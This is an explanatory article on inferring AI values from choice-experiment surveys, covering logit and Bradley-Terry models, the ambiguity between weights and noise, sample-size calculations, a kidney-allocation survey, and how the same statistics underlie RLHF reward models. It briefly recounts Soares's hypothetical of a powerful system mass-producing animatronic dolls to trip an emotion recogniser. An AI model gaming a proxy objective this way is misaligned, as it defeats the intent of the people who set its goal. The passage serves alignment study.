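# Learning human values for AI from stated-choice surveys

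## How a choice experiment turns answers into weights

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system aims that it infers from data about what people value, instead of aims that programmers write down. One possible source of data is the choice experiment, a survey in which respondents repeatedly choose between options whose features the researcher varies. The researcher then uses these choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. Economists have used the method for decades in transport, health, marketing and environmental policy, and the companies that train chatbots use nearly the same statistics to model which answers people prefer.

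The usual argument for inferring aims is that people specify them badly. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an earlier proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then have a more powerful system produce as much of it as possible. He points out that the powerful system would do best by mass-producing cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. Each patch to the goal, such as requiring that the emotions come from real humans or that the humans not be on drugs, blocks one loophole but leaves the system maximising the wrong quantity. Writing a rule by hand for spotting a cat in a video is close to impossible, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples, and Soares suggests a similar approach for values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also starts from the errors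 of manual design, and proposes learning from people's stated comparisons between pairs of alternatives.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version of value learning, in which a system learns a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that captures what humans care about well enough for the system to improve on human decisions. Researchers have mostly used choice experiments for narrower purposes, such as deciding which of two patients should get a donor kidney. Kidney exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands already use algorithms to match donors with patients, and committees often set the priorities in those algorithms ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried taking the priorities from a survey of the public instead, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

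### Why ask about cases

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people which characteristics of a patient a kidney allocation policy morally ought to take into account. Age came up 80 times (the researchers had mentioned it as an example), health matters within the patient's control, such as diet and drug use, 53 times, and other health problems 44 times. A programmer can use such a list to decide which characteristics to consider, but not how to weigh them against each other when, for example, the younger patient is also the heavier drinker.

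Published AI ethics frameworks have the same gap. They recommend both transparency and privacy but leave open what to do when the two conflict. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eleven such principles in a choice experiment with 829 people in four countries, and proposed the results as guidance for designers. On average, participants gave the most weight to privacy, fairness and transparency, and less to sustainability and solidarity.

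People also have trouble putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake, and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received only the written instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so the difficulty seems to lie more in people's ability to describe what they want than in language itself. The gap is only three percentage points, though, and about a quarter of the people got better predictions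 from their instructions. Choosing between lotteries is also very different from choosing between patients.

For many values, researchers have little behaviour to observe. Hardly anyone ever allocates a kidney, for example. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the more general point that people care about much more than their actions can show. Where records of behaviour do exist, the features of interest often occur together. Younger patients stand to gain more years of life and may also be more likely to have children at home, so a hospital's past decisions in favour of younger patients may not show which of the two mattered. A researcher who writes the cases can separate these features by describing one patient with many years to gain and no children, and another with few years to gain and three children.

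Behaviour is also ambiguous because an observer who does not know how somebody's reasoning goes wrong cannot separate that person's preferences from their mistakes. A surgeon who passes over an older patient may care less about older patients or may misjudge their prospects. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing more behaviour does not resolve this ambiguity. A choice experiment has the same problem, and deals with it by making a specific assumption about what people's errors look like.

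Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from choices with real consequences for the chooser or others, and stated when they infer it from what people say, including what they say they would choose. The kidney survey yields stated preferences because its answers don't affect which patients get a kidney. Either kind of preference ranks options, whereas a value is something a person thinks matters. Preferences are evidence about values, but *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Alignment researchers often treat them that way. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

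### The parts of a choice experiment

In *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, Bliemer and Rose break each question into a scenario that sets the context, the alternatives on offer, a profile of each alternative, and a way to respond. The profile gives the level of each of the alternative's attributes, which are the features that vary between questions. In a survey about laptops, the attributes might be processor, disk and price, with price levels of $1,800 and $2,100.

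Freedman and colleagues kept only the three most frequently mentioned attributes for their kidney survey, since mentions fell sharply after the third. The fourth, having dependents, came up only 18 times. Each attribute had two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The researchers recruited 289 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each answered all 28 questions in random order, for a total of 8,092 choices. Half the respondents saw the two patients in reversed positions on the screen, in case people favour whichever option comes first. The survey took seven minutes on average and paid a dollar.

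Respondents chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. Percentages like these rank the patients, but they depend on which other patients each one was compared with, and they do not show how much one attribute counts relative to another. To estimate that, the researcher needs a model of how people choose.

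The arithmetic is easier to follow with attributes that have natural units, so suppose a survey describes transplant patients only by the years of life they would gain and the number of dependent children they have. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, and B has two more children than A. All the figures for this pair are hypothetical.

### Attractiveness plus noise

Most choice researchers start from the idea of random utility. Each option has some attractiveness to the respondent, and it consists of a part that the researcher can compute and a part that the researcher cannot. The computable part, V, is a weighted sum of the attributes:

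V = (weight per year × years gained) + (weight per child × number of children)

The remainder is noise, which covers considerations the survey left out, lapses of attention, passing moods, and differences between people when many answer the same questions. The respondent picks the option with the higher total. Because the noise varies, the same comparison can get different answers, so the model gives a probability for each one.

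The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the idea in 1927 for judgments between pairs of stimuli. He assumed that the impression each stimulus makes varies along a normal, bell-shaped curve. The more consistently people rank one stimulus above another, the further apart the two lie on the underlying scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden connected such formulas to choices between options with measured attributes, in a model he called conditional logit. He used choices that travellers had already made to forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened, and his work on discrete choice won him a Nobel prize in 2000.

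What separates Thurstone's version from the later ones is the shape of the noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets the two side by side: normal noise gives Thurstone's model, and noise with a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right) gives Bradley and Terry's. The Gumbel assumption is popular largely because it leads to a short formula. The difference between two independent Gumbel noises follows the logistic curve, and the probability that a respondent chooses A over B becomes

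P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

This is the logit model. Put another way, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their weighted attributes.

If each year of life gained has a weight of 0.10 and each child a weight of 0.30, one child counts for as much as three years. A's ten extra years are then worth 1.0 and B's two extra children 0.6, a difference of 0.4 in A's favour. Since exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, the probability of choosing A is 1/1.67, or about 60%. If A had only six extra years, the model would predict an even split. With thirty extra years, the difference would be 2.4 and the model would predict that about 92% of answers favour A.

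Bradley and Terry's form is the same model written with a positive score p for each option, where p equals exp(V). The probability of choosing A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A difference of 0.4 in V corresponds to scores of about 1.49 and 1, so the probability is again 1.49/2.49, or about 60%.

Freedman and colleagues used this form. They fitted it once with a separate score for each of the eight patients and once with scores that depended on the three attributes. The separate scores allow a rough check on the weighted sum, which assumes that an attribute counts for the same amount regardless of the patient's other attributes. Cancer in remission lowers the log score of a young light drinker by 1.44, a young heavy drinker by 1.06, an old light drinker by 1.07 and an old heavy drinker by 1.41. The effect varies, but a single figure of about 1.2 is a reasonable approximation. By the same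 calculation, heavy drinking lowers the log score by about 2.0 and being 70 rather than 30 lowers it by about 2.4, so the age difference counted roughly twice as much as the cancer. Because the survey used only two ages, its answers cannot show whether the age penalty grows evenly from 30 to 70 or mostly near the end.

### Finding the weights

In practice the researcher has the answers and must work back to the weights. Suppose 100 people face the pair above and 60 choose A. The log-odds of choosing A are about 0.4, so ten times the weight on a year minus twice the weight on a child must equal 0.4. Weights of 0.10 and 0.30 satisfy that, but so do 0.20 and 0.80, and any number of other combinations. To narrow these down, the researcher asks a second question that cuts A's lead to four years but keeps B's two extra children. If 45 of the 100 now choose A, the log-odds fall to about −0.2. Removing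 six years lowered the log-odds by 0.6, so the weight is 0.10 per year and therefore 0.30 per child.

Real surveys have more questions than weights, and no set of weights reproduces every percentage exactly, so researchers use maximum likelihood. For any candidate set of weights, the model assigns a probability to each answer that respondents gave. The researcher multiplies these probabilities together, so two answers with predicted probabilities of 60% and 40% give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The estimate is the set of weights that makes the product of all the probabilities largest. A computer searches for it, usually by maximizing the sum of the logarithms, which is largest for the same weights.

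Freedman and colleagues give an illustration with three patients. Of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Only relative scores matter, so the researcher can set a's score at 1, which leaves two scores to fit three percentages. The best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. These scores imply 64%, 71% and 59%, each about one percentage point from the actual result.

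The formula contains only differences in attractiveness, so adding the same amount to every option changes nothing. A survey of forced choices can therefore show that people favour A over B, but not whether they consider either outcome good. Maximum likelihood also requires people to be somewhat inconsistent, with one another or with themselves, because it estimates the size of a weight from how often people choose the option it counts against. If every respondent always chose the patient with more years to gain, the fit would keep improving as the weight on years grew, and there would be no finite estimate.

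### Why the size of a weight is ambiguous

A large weight can therefore mean that people care a great deal about the attribute, or that they care moderately and answer very consistently. Suppose the noise in a group's answers is s times the standard amount. The probability of choosing A then depends on (V(A) − V(B)) / s. Doubling both the weights and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of answers to such questions can separate the two. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that in language-model training, too, binary choices identify only the gap in reward divided by the noise. Statistical software hides the problem by fixing the noise at a standard value and reporting weights on that basis.

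Three hypothetical groups show how this can mislead. The second has the same priorities as the first but answers with twice as much noise. The third is as consistent as the first but cares more about children.

| Group | Estimated weight per year | Estimated weight per child | Choose A (10 more years v. 2 more children) | Choose A (4 more years v. 2 more children) | Years equal to one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
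| First group | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60% | 45% | 3 |
| Same priorities, twice the noise | 0.05 | 0.15 | 55% | 48% | 3 |
| Children matter more | 0.10 | 0.40 | 55% | 40% | 4 |

Noise halves both weights, so comparing raw weights would wrongly suggest that the noisy group cares half as much as the first group about both children and years of life. The noisy group and the group that favours children have the same percentages on the ten-year question. The four-year question separates them, because noise moves the percentages on both questions towards 50, whereas a stronger concern for children moves them towards B. The ratio of the weights also reflects this difference, because dividing one weight by the other cancels the noise. The first group and the noisy group both have a ratio of three years per child.

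In practice, the noise varies partly with the design of the survey. Bliemer and Rose review several experiments in which the noise grew as questions described more attributes. In one of them, the number of attributes affected the noise more than any other design feature tested. The same people could therefore produce smaller raw weights when questions describe more attributes, which is a good reason to compare ratios of weights, rather than raw weights, between groups or surveys.

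A ratio of two weights cancels the noise only if the noise is the same for all the questions used to estimate both weights, and people may well answer questions about an unfamiliar medical detail more erratically than questions about children. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) borrows a model from choice research in which the noise varies from case to case, but the noise and the weights must then be estimated together. A ratio also becomes very unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

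Agreement can also inflate a weight. If nearly everyone would let a minor consideration settle an otherwise equal choice, that consideration gets a large weight. Freedman and colleagues gave their top-ranked patient a score of 1 and the same patient with cancer in remission a score of 0.24, but they caution that this does not make saving the former more than four times as important. They therefore used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to the same, maximum number of patients. In simulations of five years of matching, the survey-based priorities had the top-ranked patients matched nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) made very little difference. Breaking ties requires only an order, but an algorithm that had to weigh one top-ranked patient against two lower-ranked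 ones would also need the sizes of the scores, and the survey included no such questions.

### The same formula in language models

Companies that train chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A labeller sees a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. The company uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. It then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard way of fitting the reward model as maximum likelihood under a random utility model, usually Bradley and Terry's. The probability that a labeller prefers response A is

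P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the kidney formula with r in place of V. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it a binary logit model outright. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, does away with the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that it rests on the same formula. Smart and colleagues trace these methods to the economic theory of revealed preference. A labeller who compares two responses normally bears no consequences from the choice, however, so by the definition above the data are stated preferences.

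The neural network replaces both the weighted sum and the list of attributes. In the kidney survey, the researcher decides in advance what can count. The network receives the whole text and can respond to any feature of it, including combinations nobody thought to write down. This is a real advantage when studying what makes an answer helpful, but it leaves no attribute weights to read. Nothing in a reward model corresponds to "one child is worth three years". To get such a figure, a researcher has to construct pairs of responses that differ in a single respect and compare their rewards.

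The network's training data also lack the controls of a designed experiment. A choice researcher makes sure that years and children vary separately, whereas a labeller usually sees whatever responses a language model produced. If the more accurate responses also tend to be longer, the comparisons may not show which quality people were rewarding. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable in which a program learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well at first but failed on new pictures, because the tanks had been photographed on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one, and the program had learned to measure brightness.

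The ambiguity between weight and noise carries over, and here the size of the numbers affects how often the chatbot produces each response. Companies usually train the chatbot with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Zeng and colleagues show that the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, the reward gap between them is 0.4, and β is 0.1. Labellers prefer the better response only 60% of the time, but the trained model will produce it about 98% of the time when it produces one of the two. If the labellers had been twice as noisy, the estimated gap would have been 0.2 and the trained model would produce the better response about 88% of the time.

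A company can compensate for noise in labellers' answers by changing β if the noise is the same on every prompt. But no single value of β can correct for labellers who are careful on some prompts and erratic on others. Training then changes the model a lot on prompts where labellers answered consistently and only a little where they didn't, even if the consistent answers were about something unimportant.

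## How many respondents and questions are enough

In the example above, 60 of 100 people chose patient A, and the calculation treated that percentage as exact. In another sample of 100 people from the same population, 55 or 65 could easily choose patient A, which would change the log-odds from 0.4 to about 0.2 or 0.6. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average over repeated samples. The standard error shrinks as answers accumulate, at a rate researchers can calculate before the survey begins.

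### The precision of one weight

Suppose two patients differ by one unit on a single attribute, and about half of respondents choose each. After n answers, the proportion choosing A has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of choosing A. With p at 0.5 that comes to 0.5/√n, or five percentage points for 100 answers. To turn this into an error in the weight, the researcher needs to know how fast the proportion moves when the weight changes. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split, so an increase of 0.04 in the weight shifts the proportion by about one percentage point. Dividing the error in the proportion by the slope gives

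standard error of the weight = (0.5/√n) / 0.25 = 2/√n

The standard error is therefore 0.2 after 100 answers and 0.1 after 400.

The same result follows from the likelihood. Let y be 1 if the respondent chose A and 0 otherwise, and let d be the difference between the two options on the attribute. The logarithm of the answer's probability changes with the weight at the rate (y − p)d. The variance of this rate, p(1 − p)d², is called the information in the answer. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information summed over all answers. When d is 1 and p is 0.5, each answer contributes 0.25, so the total for n answers is n/4 and the standard error is again 2/√n.

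Some answers carry very little information. If 92% of people choose the same patient, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.07. If both patients would gain the same number of years, d is zero and the answer carries no information about the weight on years. Researchers can learn more from a given sample by avoiding such questions, but the simple case of d = 1 and near-even splits is enough to show the orders of magnitude. When several attributes vary in the same question, a choice of A may reflect any of them, and the standard errors tend to be larger than the one-weight formula implies.

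### Detecting a weight and measuring it

A weight of 0.2 turns an even choice into a 55–45 split. By convention, researchers conclude that a weight differs from zero when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors away from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the true weight is zero. If the true weight were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all surveys would miss it, because estimates fall on either side of the true value equally often. For 80% of surveys to detect it (a power of 80%), the true weight has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. For a weight of 0.2, then,

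n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² = 784 answers

or 79 people who answer ten questions each. A weight of 0.1 takes 3,136 answers, or 314 people, because halving the weight quadruples the number.

A survey that is too small will probably miss the effect, and readers may take that as evidence that people don't care. *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015), a guide for health researchers, warns policy makers not to act on a non-significant result before checking whether the study had a reasonable chance of finding an effect. When a small survey does find an effect, it tends to overstate its size. For example, with 100 answers and a true weight of 0.2, the standard error is also 0.2, so only estimates of about 0.39 or more count as significant in the right direction. About one survey in six will produce such an estimate, which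 will be nearly double the true weight or more.

Measuring a weight precisely also takes many more answers than detecting it. After 784 answers, the 95% confidence interval for a weight of 0.2 runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.34. An AI system that has to trade children against years of life needs the ratio of two weights, which is affected by the errors in both. Suppose each weight is just large enough to be detected with 80% power, so that its standard error is about 36% of its size. If the two errors are unrelated, the ratio has a standard error of roughly 50%, and an estimate that one child counts for as much as three years could easily be off by a year and a half. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 20,000 answers for two weights of 0.2, or 2,000 people answering ten questions each.

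### When people differ

Everything so far assumes that all respondents share the same weights, so that 784 answers from one person would be as good as one answer from each of 784 people. If people differ, the survey has to average over people as well as over answers. A useful approximation treats the group's weight as the average of everybody's own weight, each estimated from T answers:

variance of the estimate = (variance between people + 4/T) / N

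where N is the number of people and the standard error is the square root of the result. The term 4/T is the square of 2/√T, the standard error for one person.

Suppose the weights of individual people have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the variance between them is 0.25. With 100 people and ten questions each, the standard error is √((0.25 + 0.4)/100), or 0.081. Doubling the questions lowers it to 0.067, while doubling the people lowers it to 0.057, although both produce 2,000 answers. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error for 100 people would still be 0.05, because they are only a sample.

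| True weight | Split in an otherwise even choice | People needed if all are alike | People needed if weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60–40 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 55–45 | 79 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 52.5–47.5 | 314 | 510 |

The table is for ten questions per person, 80% power and a 5% significance level. Differences between people raise the required sample size by about 60% in each row. Because of these differences, a researcher who treats the 1,000 answers from 100 people as independent will overstate precision, reporting a standard error of 0.063 instead of 0.081.

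Extra questions are usually cheaper than extra people, and they are worth adding as long as 4/T is larger than the variance between people. With a variance of 0.25, the two are equal at 16 questions per person, and beyond that most of the remaining error comes from which people were sampled. The same applies to the comparisons used to train reward models. A company could collect a million comparisons from 40 labellers and describe those 40 people very accurately, but if their weights varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for the wider population would stay at about 0.08.

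### A rule of thumb that leaves out the size of the effect

Many researchers use a rule from Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme instead of such calculations. It sets the number of respondents at

N = 500c / (ta)

where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of questions per person and a is the number of options in each question. The survey as a whole shows N × t × a options, so the rule amounts to showing each level of that attribute about 500 times.

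Xu, Tan and Jiang (2026), in *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women*, applied the rule to a survey at a hospital in Zunyi, China. They entered four levels, ten questions and three options, which gave 67 respondents. But their paper describes only eight questions, and the third option was to decline both treatments, which the usual form of the rule does not count. With eight questions and two options, the rule gives 125 respondents.

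Xu and colleagues surveyed 670 women, which gave them far more answers than the rule required. With only 67 women, the standard errors would have been about 3.2 times as large. Of the 17 weights in the analysis, 12 differed significantly from zero, but only six would have if the smaller sample had produced the same estimates. For example, the preference for biofeedback over exercise had a weight of 0.268 and a standard error of 0.057, which would have grown to 0.18. Small standard errors don't guarantee sensible weights, though. The estimates also imply that women preferred treatments with mild discomfort to treatments with no side effects, by nearly eight standard errors. A larger sample would not have removed that result, whatever caused it.

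*Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia* (Eshun-Wilson, Mukumbwa-Mwenechanya et al., 2019) reports a survey in which HIV patients chose between two imagined clinics in each of seven questions. With at most three levels per attribute, the rule gave 107 respondents. The researchers considered that too few for conclusions about a wider population and recruited 486. The largest weight, 2.84 for visiting every three months instead of every month, would have been clear with 107 respondents. But the weight for collecting medicine at the clinic instead of in the community was only 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.65. With 107 respondents, that interval would have run from about −0.3 to 1.0, and the survey could not have shown which location patients preferred.

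The rule gives the same number for both weights because it leaves out the size of the effect, so using it amounts to assuming a particular size. For two-level attributes and two options per question, it gives a total of 500 answers, however many questions each person answers. If every question contrasts the two levels and people have the same preferences, 500 answers give 80% power to detect a weight of 0.25, but smaller weights will often go undetected.

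Simulations point to a similar threshold. In *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek generated 5,916 experiments with varying numbers of questions, options and attributes. They excluded those that needed fewer than ten respondents, then compared the sample size each remaining experiment needed with the sizes that various shortcut methods recommended. When the hardest weight to detect was above 0.3, the shortcuts mostly recommended enough people, and some recommended far more than necessary. When it was below 0.2, all of them recommended far too few. Even the best method in this range, a regression based on design features, recommended less than a third of the necessary sample in about a fifth of those cases.

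Assele and colleagues also propose their own simple rule of collecting at least 150 answers for every weight in the model. The Zunyi survey, with 17 weights and eight questions, would need 319 women. This rule at least accounts for the number of weights, but still not for their size. Orme intended his rule as a minimum and advised researchers to at least double it, according to *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, a study of women in India and Nigeria. His rule gave 75 respondents per group for that study. Doubling the sample reduces the smallest detectable weight by only about 30%.

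### Calculations that start from a guess

The alternative is to guess the weights in advance and calculate the sample from them. Bliemer and Rose start with the standard error that one respondent's complete set of answers would produce, s. If w is the guessed weight, the number of respondents has to satisfy

N > (1.96 × s / w)²

The researcher repeats this for every weight and takes the largest sample size. For ten questions of the simple kind above, s is 2/√10, or 0.63, and a weight of 0.2 requires 39 people. That is about half the 79 in the table because the formula has no term for power. Assele and colleagues point out that this corresponds to a power of 50%, so a survey of that size has only an even chance of finding the effect.

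The method of de Bekker-Grob and colleagues adds the missing allowance:

N > ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / w)²

The figures in the inner brackets depend on the researcher's chosen significance level and power, and s depends on the statistical model, the questions and the guessed weights. The guessed weights determine how evenly people are expected to split on each question, and so how much information the answers should provide. They also set the size of the effect the survey has to detect.

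Their example is a survey about osteoporosis drugs, with 16 questions that each offered two drugs or no treatment. With 80% power and a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64, four respondents were enough to detect a preference for more effective drugs, and three were enough to detect an aversion to nausea. Detecting the difference between an injection every four months and a monthly tablet, with a guessed weight of −0.21, required 190 respondents, or 241 with a two-sided test. The Johnson–Orme rule gives 63 respondents for the same survey if the no-treatment option isn't counted. That is many times more than needed to detect the aversion to nausea, but it gives only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference between the injection and the tablet.

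de Bekker-Grob and colleagues then compared the standard errors that their method predicted for 117 patients with those from the actual survey, and describe the two as quite similar. For several weights they were, but the error on the general attractiveness of taking any drug was 0.218, twice the predicted 0.109, and the error on nausea was 0.104 instead of 0.065. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, a twofold error in the prediction means a fourfold error in the number of patients. One possible reason is that patients differed in how willing they were to take drugs at all, which the model behind the prediction ignored.

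Getting a good guess is the main difficulty. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues suggest a pilot survey of perhaps 20 to 40 people, but a pilot of that size measures small weights very poorly. With 30 people, ten questions each and the differences between people assumed earlier, the standard error is about 0.15. If the true weight is 0.2, the pilot could easily produce 0.05 or 0.35. An estimate of 0.05 would lead the researcher to recruit over 2,000 people, and an estimate of 0.35 would lead them to recruit 42, when the correct number is 128. Bliemer and Rose therefore recommend using the results only as rough figures, to tell whether a study needs tens, hundreds or thousands of respondents. *The value of social interactions and incentives*, for example, reports that applying the method to pilot data on a COVID-19 contact-tracing tool in Singapore gave a figure of 1,481 respondents.

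A researcher can avoid part of the problem by setting w to the smallest weight that would change a decision, instead of using the pilot's estimate. If a hospital would ignore any preference weaker than a 55–45 split, the survey must be able to detect a weight of 0.2, even if the pilot estimate was larger. The pilot is then needed only to predict how evenly people will split on each question, and a rough guess can predict that reasonably well.

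Many studies still don't use such calculations. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues found that, of 69 health-related choice experiments published in 2012, 22 had fewer than 100 respondents and 49 did not clearly report how the researchers chose their sample size. One liver cancer study cited an earlier pilot that had worked with 20 people to support its sample size. Monzani, Petrocchi and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatments*, planned for 510 patients and wrote that they knew of no statistical tool for estimating the sample size, although de Bekker-Grob and colleagues had published one, with computer code, six years earlier.

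Population size makes almost no difference to the number of respondents needed when they are a small share of the population. Ashmore, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?*, considered a sample-size calculation unhelpful because Britain's National Health Service has only 4,889 general surgeons. They relied instead on the view that slightly more than 100 respondents are typically enough. But their 148 respondents were about 3% of the surgeons, which reduces the standard errors by only 1.5% compared with an unlimited population.

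Each surgeon judged 25 cases, which was ample for detecting the strongest influences. The odds of starting nutritional support were 26 times as high for patients likely to go more than a week without eating as for those likely to go one to four days. Moderate weight loss had no significant effect, with an odds ratio of 0.95 and a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.17. The width of that interval suggests that the survey had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its coefficient was about 0.29 or more, which would raise the odds by a third. Moderate weight loss may therefore have a small effect on surgeons' decisions, in either direction, that the survey could not detect.

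### Was the kidney survey large enough?

Freedman and colleagues estimated the weights in their kidney allocation algorithm from only 289 people. For all 28 pairs of patients, with weights of about 2.4 for age, 2.0 for heavy drinking and 1.2 for cancer in remission, the information formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for each weight if all respondents had the same weights. If respondents' weights varied with a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors would still be below 0.1.

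The algorithm used the weights only to rank patients, so sampling error matters only if it could have changed the order. The two patients with the closest scores were a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker with the same health, whose log scores differed by about 0.4. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 40 respondents if the difference were the same for everyone, or about 90 if it varied between people with a standard deviation of 1. The 289 respondents were more than enough by this standard, though the Johnson–Orme rule would have required only 18.

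A modest sample was enough for the survey because the effects were so large, as might be expected when it tested the three most frequently mentioned characteristics and compared ages as far apart as 30 and 70. If it had added less prominent characteristics or compared patients of 50 and 55, the effects would probably have been much smaller, and the same number of people might not have been enough to rank the patients.

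### Groups, interactions and individuals

A sample large enough to estimate an average for the whole population can be far too small to compare groups within it. If a researcher splits the sample into two equal halves, the estimate from each half has twice the variance of the estimate from the whole sample. The variance of the difference between the halves is the sum of their variances, so it is four times that of the whole-sample estimate. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between men and women therefore takes about 510 people under the assumptions used above, compared with 128 to detect an average weight of 0.2. If the difference is half as large as the average weight, which is quite plausible, the number rises to about 2,040.

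The Zambian survey shows why groups still matter. Patients overall had a modest preference for collecting medicine at the clinic, but urban and rural patients had opposite preferences. Eshun-Wilson and colleagues estimated a weight on clinic collection of 1.32 for urban patients and −0.74 for rural patients, who on average preferred collection in the community. The 95% intervals for the two groups were more than twice as wide as the interval for the whole sample, and the rural one ran from −1.47 to −0.01. Only about 75 of the 486 patients were rural. A health ministry could be fairly confident that the two groups differed, but it would know very little about how strongly rural patients felt.

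Researchers who compare many groups also get more false positives. If they test ten differences at the 5% level and none of them is real, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. Testing each difference at the 0.5% level brings that chance back to about 5%, but requires about 70% more respondents for the same power.

Detecting interactions between attributes similarly takes more respondents. In the kidney survey, cancer in remission seemed to matter somewhat more for a young light drinker than for a young heavy drinker. To establish such an interaction, the researcher has to compare the effect of cancer in one part of the data with its effect in another, just as when comparing two groups of people. The number of pairs that could interact also grows quickly, from three with three attributes to 45 with ten. The Johnson–Orme rule partly allows for interactions by replacing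 c with the largest product of the levels of any two attributes, so a survey with four-level attributes needs four times as many respondents. Like the basic rule, this version does not adjust for how small the interactions are.

An AI assistant for one person needs that person's own weights, which are even harder to estimate. If the person answers 28 questions, the standard error is about 0.38 at best, which is too large to detect a weight of 0.2. Detecting it would require 784 answers. At the kidney survey's pace of about 15 seconds per question, that would take more than three hours, and boredom would probably change the person's answers before the end.

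The usual remedy is to combine a person's answers with everybody else's. If the variance between people is 0.25 and a person has answered ten questions, the best combination gives about 38% of the weight to that person's own answers and the rest to the group average. After 28 questions, their own answers get about 64%. Predictions improve on average but get worse for people with unusual values, because the method pulls their estimates towards the group average. Something similar may explain why Ellis and Huang's AI agent could predict people's choices between lotteries from so few examples. A language model can presumably already predict fairly well how most people choose, and a few examples are enough to adjust its predictions.

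### Why reward models need so many comparisons

A kidney survey estimates three weights, but a reward model may depend on thousands of features, and each additional weight adds error to the predictions. Suppose a company wants to predict how people would choose between two options that differ by one unit on each of k features. It estimates the k weights from n answers, and the errors in those estimates are unrelated. Each estimated weight has a variance of 4/n, so the predicted difference in attractiveness has a variance of 4k/n and a standard error of 2√(k/n). With three features and 784 answers, the standard error is 0.12, which is small enough to be useful. With 300 features it is 1.2, and an error of that size would turn a true 50–50 split into a predicted 77–23. The company would need 100 times as many answers to bring the standard error back down to 0.12.

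Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general bound with the same pattern. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and show that with high probability the error is at most a constant times √(k/n). Doubling the number of features therefore takes about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The constant is larger when some responses can be much better than others, because almost everyone then chooses the same response and p(1 − p) is small. The bound measures error on comparisons like those in the training data, so it guarantees little about kinds of response that labellers never compared. It applies to a neural network only if the company keeps the features fixed and trains just the final layer of weights.

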